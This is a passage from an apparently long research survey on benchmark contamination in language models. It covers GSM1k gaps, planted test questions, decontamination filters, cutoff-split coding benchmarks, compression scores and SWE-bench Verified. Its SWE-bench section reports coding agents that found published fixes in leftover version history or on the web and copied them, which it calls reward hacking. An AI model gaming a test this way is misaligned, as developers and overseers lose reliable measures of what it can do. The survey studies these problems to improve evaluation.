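Here xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters. Normalizing by characters makes models that use different tokens comparable. A higher value means the model is more likely to generate the problem word for word. The rank correlation with the gap was 0.36, a real but modest link. The abstract labels this figure r², but the analysis gives it as the correlation itself.

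Several models do not fit the pattern. The base version of Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest log-probability and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions had the highest, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had a large gap but a fairly low log-probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on any of its problems, by collecting similar problems or by keeping whichever version scores best.

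The leading models may have had small gaps because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

As with leaked items in vulnerability detection, memorising test problems raises a model's score only on those it would otherwise get wrong. Memorising a fifth of the test adds about 10 points for a model that could solve half of it unaided, but only 0.20 × (1 − 0.93), or 1.4 points, for one that could solve 93%. At that level, chance alone can shift the gap between scores on the original and new tests by about 2 points. GPT-4o's gap of 0.2 points therefore suggests that its GSM8K score was close to its real ability on such problems,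 though it doesn't rule out that the model had seen GSM8K.

### Planting test questions in the training data

Several groups have measured the effect of leaked questions by planting them in their own models' training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into web text. They repeated some questions 4, 12, 32 or 144 times and left 10,000 out. They also removed near-copies within the benchmarks, so that learning one question would not help a model answer another.

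The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount known as Chinchilla-optimal after the model that popularised it.

| Parameters | Never planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

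Including four copies of the test questions in the training text raises the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by 16. A single copy of 10,000 questions would make up about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training text.

More training text reduces the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies raised the score by 18 points after training on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, but had no measurable effect after 15 times that amount. In another run, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies early in training. After the model trained on a further five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text, even questions repeated 144 times no longer raised the score. The effect disappeared only if the later text was new. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, part of the effect remained.

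Similar forgetting also appeared in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to its training data partway through training raised accuracy by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training.

One cause is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. With a constant learning rate γ and decay setting λ, the share of an update that survives T later steps is

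w = (1 − γλ)ᵀ

If γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Forgetting was actually faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, though they could not test this directly.

Forgetting may not always be complete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted the same benchmark questions and found that 144 copies still had a significant effect after further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. But the smallest number of copies also had a significant effect while intermediate numbers did not, so differences between the groups of questions may have distorted the results.

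Answering a multiple-choice question takes less memorization than writing out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems, to the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Scores barely rose with 10 copies or fewer but rose sharply at around 100. The gains vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

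Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics from them. This conclusion is convincing for these models, which solved almost none of the problems without contamination. A more capable model might learn something from the solutions that it could use elsewhere.

Randomness in how a language model chooses each token also disrupts its recall of a written solution. A setting called the temperature controls this randomness. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, and those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of about 2. Zhang and colleagues ran the open models at temperature 0, where recall works best.

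### Reworded copies and late training

Test items inflate scores more when they leak into fine-tuning than into earlier training, because the model has little or no later training in which to forget them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% for one trained on 1.2 million. Leaking the tests therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as much clean data.

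Leaked items can raise scores even when they are not exact copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same task as a test item in different words. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On the reasoning test MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. When duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

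Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, which suggests that the models had learned the style of one test rather than a general skill. This evidence is weaker for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the comparison test. Part of the gain also came from the worked solutions in the training data, which Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, had written.

GSM1k's annotators worked from GSM8K examples, so a model trained on many GSM8K-like problems could improve on both tests. The gap between its two scores would then leave out much of what the model had gained from preparing for this kind of test.

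### Searching for test items

Developers try to remove test items before training, mostly by matching text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the Institute of Foundation Models did this for a family of six open models, most of them trained on 22 trillion tokens. The software searches every training document for any run of eight tokens that also appears in a benchmark question. It then extends the match as far as possible and scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare phrases. The developers deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

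The developers searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. They deleted 88,625 documents from the datasets they had finished cleaning. Of these, 966 contained a total of 5,218 matches with GSM8K's test set. In the worst-affected dataset, only 0.026% of documents had matches. The developers acknowledge that their search misses paraphrased and translated items. This gap is considerable because the corpus has about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and models produce much of such text by rewriting existing material.

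Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often text matching misses semantic duplicates. They collected duplicates of items in two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP, from Olmo 3's training data and ran several developers' published filters on them. The table shows the share of duplicates each filter removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (matching 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
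| GPT-3 (matching 13-word sequences) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Olmo's developers had already cleaned their data by standard methods, which had probably removed the duplicates that were easiest to find. But cleaning can also miss exact copies. At least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set of logic puzzles was still in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The developers have since corrected this.

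To find the reworded duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to select the training items most similar to each test item. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked whether each pair posed the same task. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, it identified at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs whose tasks only partly overlapped, and wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs.

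An error rate of 5.5% is serious when the judge examines 100 candidates for each test item. Even if none of them were duplicates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The team therefore had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck the pairs that the first judge had accepted. The final finding that every MBPP problem and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had duplicates depends heavily on that second check. The search also takes a lot of computing power. Embedding the fine-tuning data and only 1% of the pretraining data took two days on eight high-end processors.

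### What a gap of zero can hide

Some researchers try to repair a contaminated model's score by changing how it generates answers, so that it stops reciting memorised solutions. They usually consider the repair successful if the model's average score returns to that of a clean model. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, tested this standard on GSM8K. They made a clean version of Llama 2 7B by fine-tuning it on problems from GSM8K's training set, then contaminated a copy with 660 of the 1,319 test problems. For each test problem, they sampled 50 answers from each model and recorded the share that were correct.

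Let Δ(q) be the repaired model's share of correct answers on problem q minus the clean model's share. The usual measure averages these differences first and then ignores the sign, while the alternative ignores the sign first:

average gap = |mean of Δ(q)|

per-problem gap = mean of |Δ(q)|

If a repair leaves one problem 0.4 too high and pushes another 0.4 too low, the average gap is 0 even though each problem is off by 0.4.

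This happened with LNE-blocking, a method that Hou and Jiao helped develop. It cut the average gap from 0.324 to 0.021, an apparent recovery of 94%. But it left many scores too high and pushed others too low, so the per-problem gap fell only by about half, from 0.379 to 0.188.

The per-problem gap can also mislead, because the clean model rarely solved most of the problems. A repair that made the model fail every time would score 0.219, better than no repair. Hou and colleagues therefore group the problems by how often the clean model solves them and give each group equal weight. By this measure, failing every time scores worst, at 0.490. The unrepaired model scores 0.326 and LNE-blocking 0.293. The team's new method, RailCap, scores best of the methods tested at 0.191, which is still more than half of the unrepaired model's error.

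These measures require a clean version of the same model, which outsiders don't have for a commercial system. With GSM8K and GSM1k, outsiders can compare only a model's average scores on two different sets of problems, and opposite errors can cancel out in those averages too. If GSM1k is slightly easier than GSM8K, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, a model could gain two points on GSM8K from memorised problems and still score the same on both tests.

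## Programming contests split at the training cutoff

Scale AI had to pay people to write the new problems in GSM1k, but programming contests produce new problems every week. The host websites record each contest's date, and these dates are far more reliable than malware timestamps. A researcher can therefore split several years of problems at a model's training cutoff and compare how many the model solves on each side. The model may have seen the older problems and their solutions in training, while the newer ones form a post-cutoff holdout. This comparison is a natural experiment because it arises without anyone assigning problems to groups.

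Several well-known models did much worse on the newer problems. It is harder to show that memorisation was the cause, because the newer problems may also have been more difficult.

### GPT-4 and copies on GitHub

In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest site Codeforces, but none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* with 8,116 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both with a training cutoff of September 2021, write a program for each problem, then ran the programs on the site's test cases.

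The team also tested whether models did better on problems with more copies online, which they estimated by counting mentions of each problem's name or number in public code on GitHub. If the models had learned from such code, they should do better on problems with many mentions, but only on those published before the cutoff. The analysis controlled for the site's difficulty rating.

Before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions multiplied GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 1.045 (95% confidence interval 1.039 to 1.051). After the cutoff, the factor was 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the factor was 1.025 before the cutoff and 1.014 after it, though the later increase could be due to chance.

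A general rise in difficulty would not produce this pattern, because the analysis compares problems from the same period. But the link is weak, since multiplying the odds by 1.045 raises a 50% chance to only 51.1%. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 had trained on Codeforces problems, but it doesn't show how much that training raised the model's score. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They seem to be calculated as if every test case were a separate trial, although cases run on the same program tend to pass or fail together. GPT-4 also recalled the titles of widely copied problems no better than those of other problems.

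Roberts and colleagues found a stronger link on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number. They asked the models only for the answer, which is much easier to memorise than a program. The factor for GPT-4 was 1.478 on puzzles published before the cutoff. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 puzzles published after the cutoff.

### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) turned this comparison into a benchmark that could grow. It collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with its contest date. Testers score a model only on problems newer than the model's training cutoff, or newer than its release if the developer has not published a cutoff. By May 2024, the benchmark had 511 problems from the preceding year, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder. A model makes ten attempts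 at each problem, and the main score, pass@1, is the average share of its programs that pass every test.

The table shows how seven models did on problems from successive months.

| Model | Cutoff or release | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Instruct 33B | Released September 2023 | Sharp drop on LeetCode problems after August 2023 |
| GPT-4o | Cutoff November 2023 | Drop on LeetCode problems from November 2023 |
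| Codestral | Not given | 36.5% up to January 2024, 28.3% afterwards |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Cutoff April 2023 | No large change |
| Claude 3 | Cutoff August 2023 | No large change |
| Gemini Pro | Released December 2023 | No large change |
| Mistral Large | Released February 2024 | No large change |

DeepSeek had the sharpest drop. Its base model, before fine-tuning, solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. Monthly scores are noisy because there are only about 20 LeetCode problems a month, but chance cannot explain a drop that large.

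On AtCoder problems, all the models' scores stayed fairly stable, perhaps because fewer AtCoder solutions were in the training data. Jain and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Codestral had probably trained on the older LeetCode problems.

### The contest benchmarks in 2026

LiveCodeBench is no longer very current. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, still uses the benchmark's sixth release, whose 1,055 problems date from May 2023 to April 2025. All of them predate GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff of April 2026, so none can serve as a holdout for that model.

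Testing on contests held after a model's cutoff can change a study's conclusion. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of AI-written code and tests ten techniques meant to make such code more readable, efficient or secure. On HumanEval+, an older public test that models have probably trained on, almost every technique lowered the share of correct programs from the two strongest models, by up to 9.94 percentage points. On contest problems that appeared after the models' cutoffs, taken from the newer benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Much of the apparent harm therefore seems specific to the older test.

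Other benchmarks also use dated problems. *InteractBench* (2026) uses contest tasks in which some of the information is hidden at the start. It scores six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on the problems from a given year onwards, then repeats this with later starting years. The scores changed gradually, with no sudden drop. LiveBench, which also covers mathematics, reasoning and language, replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, according to *Position* (2026).

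### Harder problems or unfamiliar ones

The main objection to these studies is that a model may do worse on later problems simply because they are harder. Roberts and colleagues found that the median length of the public test inputs on Codeforces rose from 18 characters before September 2021 to 38 afterwards, and longer inputs may be harder to handle.

The LiveCodeBench results are some evidence that LeetCode did not suddenly become much harder in September 2023. GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff is earlier than every problem in the benchmark, so it should have had no advantage on the older ones. If the problems had become much harder, its score should have dropped along with DeepSeek's, but it stayed steady.

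In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same algorithms still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the later problems in their original wording, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions. If the later problems had required harder algorithms, the drop should have remained. The models more likely recognised the wording of the older problems, although the rewriting may also have changed how hard some of them were.

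The same experiment shows that a model can have trained on a test's source material without its accuracy dropping at the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues also had o4-mini turn theorems from dated mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions. Across eight models, accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after the cutoff. They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of some of the same papers. The three models tested on these scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower when the papers were published after the cutoff.

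The team took 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated how much each of 10,000 training documents had influenced an answer. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but for only 17.5% of the questions written by o4-mini. A smooth curve like the one in *InteractBench* is therefore weak evidence that the test problems were absent from the training data.

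### Subtracting the change in difficulty

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, set out to measure how much leakage adds to a score. As with GSM1k, the gap between one model's scores before and after its training cutoff is not enough to separate the effect of memorised answers from that of harder problems. They proved that testing the model on more problems does not help, so researchers need another source of information.

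For programming problems, Zhang and Stadie get this information from control models whose cutoffs lie after all the problems. These models may have seen every problem, so the target model's cutoff has no special meaning for them. If their scores also fall at that date, the likely reason is that the problems became harder. The estimate is

J = (T_before − T_after) − (C_before − C_after)

where T is the share of problems the target model solves, C is the average share the controls solve, and "before" and "after" refer to the target's cutoff.

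In an invented example, the target solves 60% of problems from before its cutoff and 45% from after it, a gap of 15 points. The controls solve 80% and 72%, a gap of 8 points. J is 15 − 8 = 7 points, and the other 8 points, about half of the target's drop, come from harder problems.

The subtraction works only if harder problems lower both scores by the same amount. With the same problems and target but stronger controls that solved 98% and 96%, the controls' gap would be 2 points and J would be 13. The controls' own leakage also must not change abruptly at the target's cutoff.

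Zhang and Stadie applied the formula to LiveCodeBench problems from within 160 days of each model's cutoff. For GPT-4o, this meant about 207 problems before the cutoff and 194 after. They took the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the benchmark's published results and ran the other four models themselves.

| Model | Cutoff | J | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | +0.090 | Above zero |
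| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | +0.095 | Above zero |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | +0.005 | −0.058 to +0.072 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | July 2024 | +0.051 | −0.013 to +0.115 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −0.119 | −0.185 to −0.051 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | December 2024 | −0.002 | −0.078 to +0.075 |

After adjusting for difficulty, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems from just before their training cutoffs than of those from just after. The same calculation at five other dates for each model gave no estimates significantly different from zero. When easy, medium and hard problems were compared separately, GPT-4o's estimate stayed almost the same, at 8.9 points. Claude's fell to 7.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 15.6 that includes zero, so the evidence for Claude is weaker.

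The results for the four newer models are less clear. DeepSeek-V3's largest jumps are in April and May 2024, not at its stated cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie do not count it as a detection. GPT-5's value is negative, which helpful memorisation cannot cause. By the formula, a negative value means GPT-5 held up better on the later problems than the controls did, although the paper's explanation reverses this. Either way, GPT-5 and its controls responded differently to the change in problems, which breaks the method's main assumption.

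Even the clear estimates apply only near the cutoff, so they don't justify subtracting 9 points from GPT-4o's whole LiveCodeBench score. To estimate leakage across all the problems, Zhang and Stadie first used as a control an older GPT-4 that could not have seen any of them. This gave estimates of 0.145 to 0.168, but they rejected the control because the older model's results rose and fell so differently from GPT-4o's. They also extended the trend in GPT-4o's later scores backwards, but the size and even the sign of the correction depended on the curve they fitted.

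### The same method outside programming

Zhang and Stadie also applied their methods to forecasts of real events, where a model's training data may already contain the outcome. They scored each forecast by subtracting its squared error from that of a crowd of human forecasters, so a positive score means the model was more accurate than the crowd.

As a check, the researchers tested five leading models only on events decided after each model's cutoff and compared their scores on the earlier and later halves of those events. No model could have memorised an outcome, but four of the five scored significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A model's training data is less out of date just after its cutoff than a year later, so its forecasts get worse over time even without leakage. When the researchers tested all five models on events from the same few months, the gaps were too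 small to distinguish from chance.

They then tested their estimates on leakage they had planted. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 past questions, except that only one copy's documents gave the outcomes. The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy that had seen the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. But a question-by-question comparison of the two copies showed an average gain of only 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the contaminated copy had learned to lean towards "no". This hurt its forecasts after the cutoff and made the jump larger, so the jump correctly indicated contamination but overstated how much the model gained from it.

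GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage among current models. Zhang and Stadie compared its forecasts of past events with forecasts that two related models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger before its December 2025 cutoff than after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff and 339 from after it. At dates where no jump should exist, the method produced values of up to 0.048, so the result is above the noise, but not by a wide margin.

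A different comparison, with models from other companies as controls, found no significant jump for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Kimi K2.6. However, the smallest effect these tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.053 to 0.111, depending on the model. The estimates also varied with the control: Qwen3.5's was 0.020 with GPT-5 and 0.055 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, though neither differed significantly from zero.

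### Why the cutoff is a blurred line

All these comparisons need a date for splitting the problems. Developers usually state cutoffs only to the month, and for Qwen3.5 Zhang and Stadie could find only the year. Researchers can also disagree about the date. Zhang and Stadie list DeepSeek-R1 among the control models with cutoffs after April 2025, when the last LiveCodeBench problems appeared. *Test of Time* puts the original DeepSeek-R1's cutoff in October 2023 and a later version's in July 2024.

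If DeepSeek-R1's cutoff is October 2023, the same as GPT-4o's, subtracting DeepSeek-R1's drop would hide some of GPT-4o's leakage. But the choice of control made little difference, since GPT-4o's estimate was 0.086 with DeepSeek-R1 as the only control and 0.094 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even an accurate cutoff date does not divide the training data cleanly. New web crawls contain many old pages, as Cheng and colleagues showed with Wikipedia. The boundary was sharper for New York Times articles, which, like contest problems, change little after publication. For models whose web data ended in 2020, articles published from early that year onward were harder to predict.

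Excluding a website does not keep its content out of training data. FalconRW excludes wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues found plenty of Wikipedia text in it that had been copied onto other sites. Contest problems can presumably enter training data the same way, through blogs, tutorials and public code.

Later training stages can add data from after a model's stated cutoff. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of such data. Roberts and colleagues suspect something similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it still did slightly better on widely copied problems published after September 2021.

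These faults tend to make a jump at the cutoff smaller. Problems from the last weeks before the cutoff may be missing from the training data because few copies existed yet, and some later problems may have been included. A model may therefore have memorised many problems even if its scores show no jump. For a tester who only wants a clean score, the later problems are the greater danger, and leaving a gap after the cutoff gives some protection. Zhang and Stadie left 30 days in their check of the five leading models. Using only problems published after a model's release is safer still, but waiting for enough of them takes time.

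### What constant renewal costs

A test that must be newer than the model is usually small. When Jain and colleagues removed the problems that DeepSeek might have seen, 349 of the 511 were left. For a model that solves half of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 349) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points either way. On the 88 hard problems, it is about 10 points. LiveCodeBench collected roughly 40 problems a month in its first year, so a model tested three months after its cutoff would face about 120 new problems, with a margin of 9 points. Many of the differences that developers advertise between rival models are smaller than that.

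A fair comparison of two models requires problems published after both models' training cutoffs. Adding a new model to the comparison can therefore shorten the usable period and change an older model's score, even though the older model has not changed.

Scores from different editions are not directly comparable either. LiveBench is scheduled to replace all its questions about every six months. If the best score rises from 60% to 65% in that time, the models may have improved or the new questions may be easier. Questions can also get harder over time. *Test of Time* suggests that its models did better on questions from later papers because the growing number of papers included more trivial results.

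Testers could link scores from different editions by running the old models on every new edition, but developers withdraw old models. Zhang, Dev and colleagues wanted to test their rewritten problems on Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-Instruct, two of the models in the original LiveCodeBench study, and found that neither was still available. Keeping some questions in every edition would also link the scores, but those questions would gradually end up in training data.

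### Scoring the prediction of new text

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) avoids part of this work by using ordinary new text, which needs no questions or answer key. It measures how well a language model predicts the text, reported as how much the model could compress it.

The link between prediction and compression comes from information theory. A program that expects the next token with probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Adding these up over a document gives its ideal code length B:

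B = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The compression rate compares this with the document's original size of n bytes, each of which has 8 bits:

compression rate = 100 × B / (8n)

If a model's probabilities give a 1,000-byte article a code length of 480 bits, the rate is 100 × 480/8,000, or 6%, and a lower rate is better.

For the July 2026 edition, Tan and colleagues collected 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. They tested 80 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet turned into assistants. The table shows compression rates for five of them.

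| Model | Parameters | English fiction | Mathematics papers | Python code | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.3 billion | 9.17% | 5.98% | 4.15% | 6.00% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.7 billion | 9.73% | 5.78% | 4.24% | 6.24% |
| RWKV7-G1J-13.3B | 13.3 billion | 9.30% | 6.13% | 4.42% | 6.31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | 9.89% | 6.36% | 5.08% | 6.79% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 12.52% | 7.81% | 6.27% | 8.62% |

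The design makes small samples much less of a problem. Each attempt at a contest problem yields one pass-or-fail result, while every token in a document contributes to the compression rate, and new text appears in practically unlimited amounts. The score is also less sensitive to prompts and answer formats because the model does not have to follow instructions.

New text can still contain old material, such as a paragraph repeated from an earlier news article or code that programmers have copied for years. Tan and colleagues remove near-duplicates within the test set but acknowledge that a recent publication date does not guarantee a clean test. Models with later cutoffs may also predict recent names and events better, though this advantage seems limited. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, predicted the July 2026 news better than the newer Qwen3-8B did (a rate of 8.01% against 8.61%, where lower is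 better).

Each edition uses different text, so a lower compression rate in the next one may mean only that the new samples are more predictable. The method also requires the probability that a model assigned to every token, which many hosted services do not provide, so it suits open models best. Tan and colleagues found that models with lower compression rates on technical text also tended to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But the method measures only prediction, while solving a contest problem takes a program that passes every test. A model can predict most of a program's tokens correctly and still get a decisive line wrong.

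## SWE-bench Verified and the ageing of software repair tasks

Since 2023, the SWE-bench family of benchmarks (SWE stands for software engineering) has tested language models on fixing real bugs from public projects. This is closer to what most professional programmers do, which is change existing code, than contest problems that ask for one new program. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, came out in August 2024, and its scores became a standard part of new model announcements. OpenAI, which had created it, stopped using it after eighteen months. By then, leading models could reproduce some of the answers from memory, and many of the tasks they still failed had faulty tests.

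### How a bug report becomes a test

SWE-bench takes its tasks from bug reports and fixes on GitHub, a website where programmers publish and discuss code. A user reports a bug by opening an issue, and a developer later submits a change that fixes it, usually with new tests, which are short programs that check how the software behaves. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's files) as it stood just before the fix, but not the tests. It usually works as an agent, meaning that a surrounding program runs it in a loop and lets it search files, edit them and execute code.

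Two sets of tests decide the result, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and should still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes. Its code does not have to resemble the developers' own fix, known as the gold patch.

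The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Some were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests checked details that nobody could have guessed. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 for the Verified version. OpenAI had a safety reason for wanting a reliable score. According to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

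### Familiar files and remembered fixes

The projects are public, along with their bug reports, fixes and tests, and developers of language models train on public code. All the tasks date from 2023 or earlier, before the training cutoffs of current models. Researchers therefore cannot compare a current model's results on tasks from before and after its cutoff, as they did with contest problems. Instead, they have looked for knowledge that a model could not have obtained from the task itself.

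In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The best model named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks. On 245 similar tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, no model got more than 53% right. The issue text revealed the file's location in 27.0% of the Verified tasks and 25.7% of the others, but the gap remained when Liang and colleagues excluded those tasks.

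Some of this may be legitimate knowledge. An experienced user of Django, the web framework that supplies nearly half of the Verified tasks, could often guess the right file too. The outside projects may also be harder to navigate. Liang and colleagues compared file counts for some of their test sets, but not for these projects. But they found that models were less accurate on 217 mostly newer tasks from the benchmark's own projects, which suggests some memory of the older tasks themselves. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) reports an even larger gap, with models six times better at finding the edited files on Verified than on comparison data.

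In another experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch had changed and asked the models to rewrite them from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also occurred in the real function. The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified tasks, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on the newer tasks from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects. The most useful comparison is between the Verified tasks and the newer tasks, because both come from the same projects with the same coding habits.

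The models also received the lines of code just before each change and had to continue them. Depending on the model, they reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks. This is weaker evidence, because a changed passage can be a single predictable line and because Liang and colleagues did not run the same test on other projects.

### Later commits left in the test environment

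An agent can also find the answer during the test. Each task comes with an environment containing the repository and its version history, the record of every past commit. Programmers use this history to find out when and why a bug appeared, so it makes sense to let agents see it too. The maintainers of SWE-bench set the code back to its state before the fix and tried to hide all later commits. It emerged in 2025 that some environments still held later commits, including the fixes, which a few agents had found and copied.

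The maintainers said that the fault had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, and that only recent models had begun to exploit it. But they had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old runs, so the number of affected results is uncertain. They fixed the fault by removing the later commits from the environments and did further cleaning in early 2026.

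A later experiment suggests that the problem grew as agents became more resourceful. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* tested Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type. Jain ran the experiment at Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and has its own model, in environments that Cursor had copied before the repair. Another model read 731 runs. In 57%, the agent had found the published fix on the web, and in 9% it had found it in the version history. Cleaning the history would therefore have stopped only a small part of the copying.

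When Jain removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Losing access to the answers may not explain the whole drop, because agents without the internet also lose documentation that a human programmer would consult. However, Opus 4.6's result suggests that the restriction itself has little effect on scores, at least for a model that does not depend much on the web.

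### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the score. The best published result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

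The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82:

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular solution | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the issue does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

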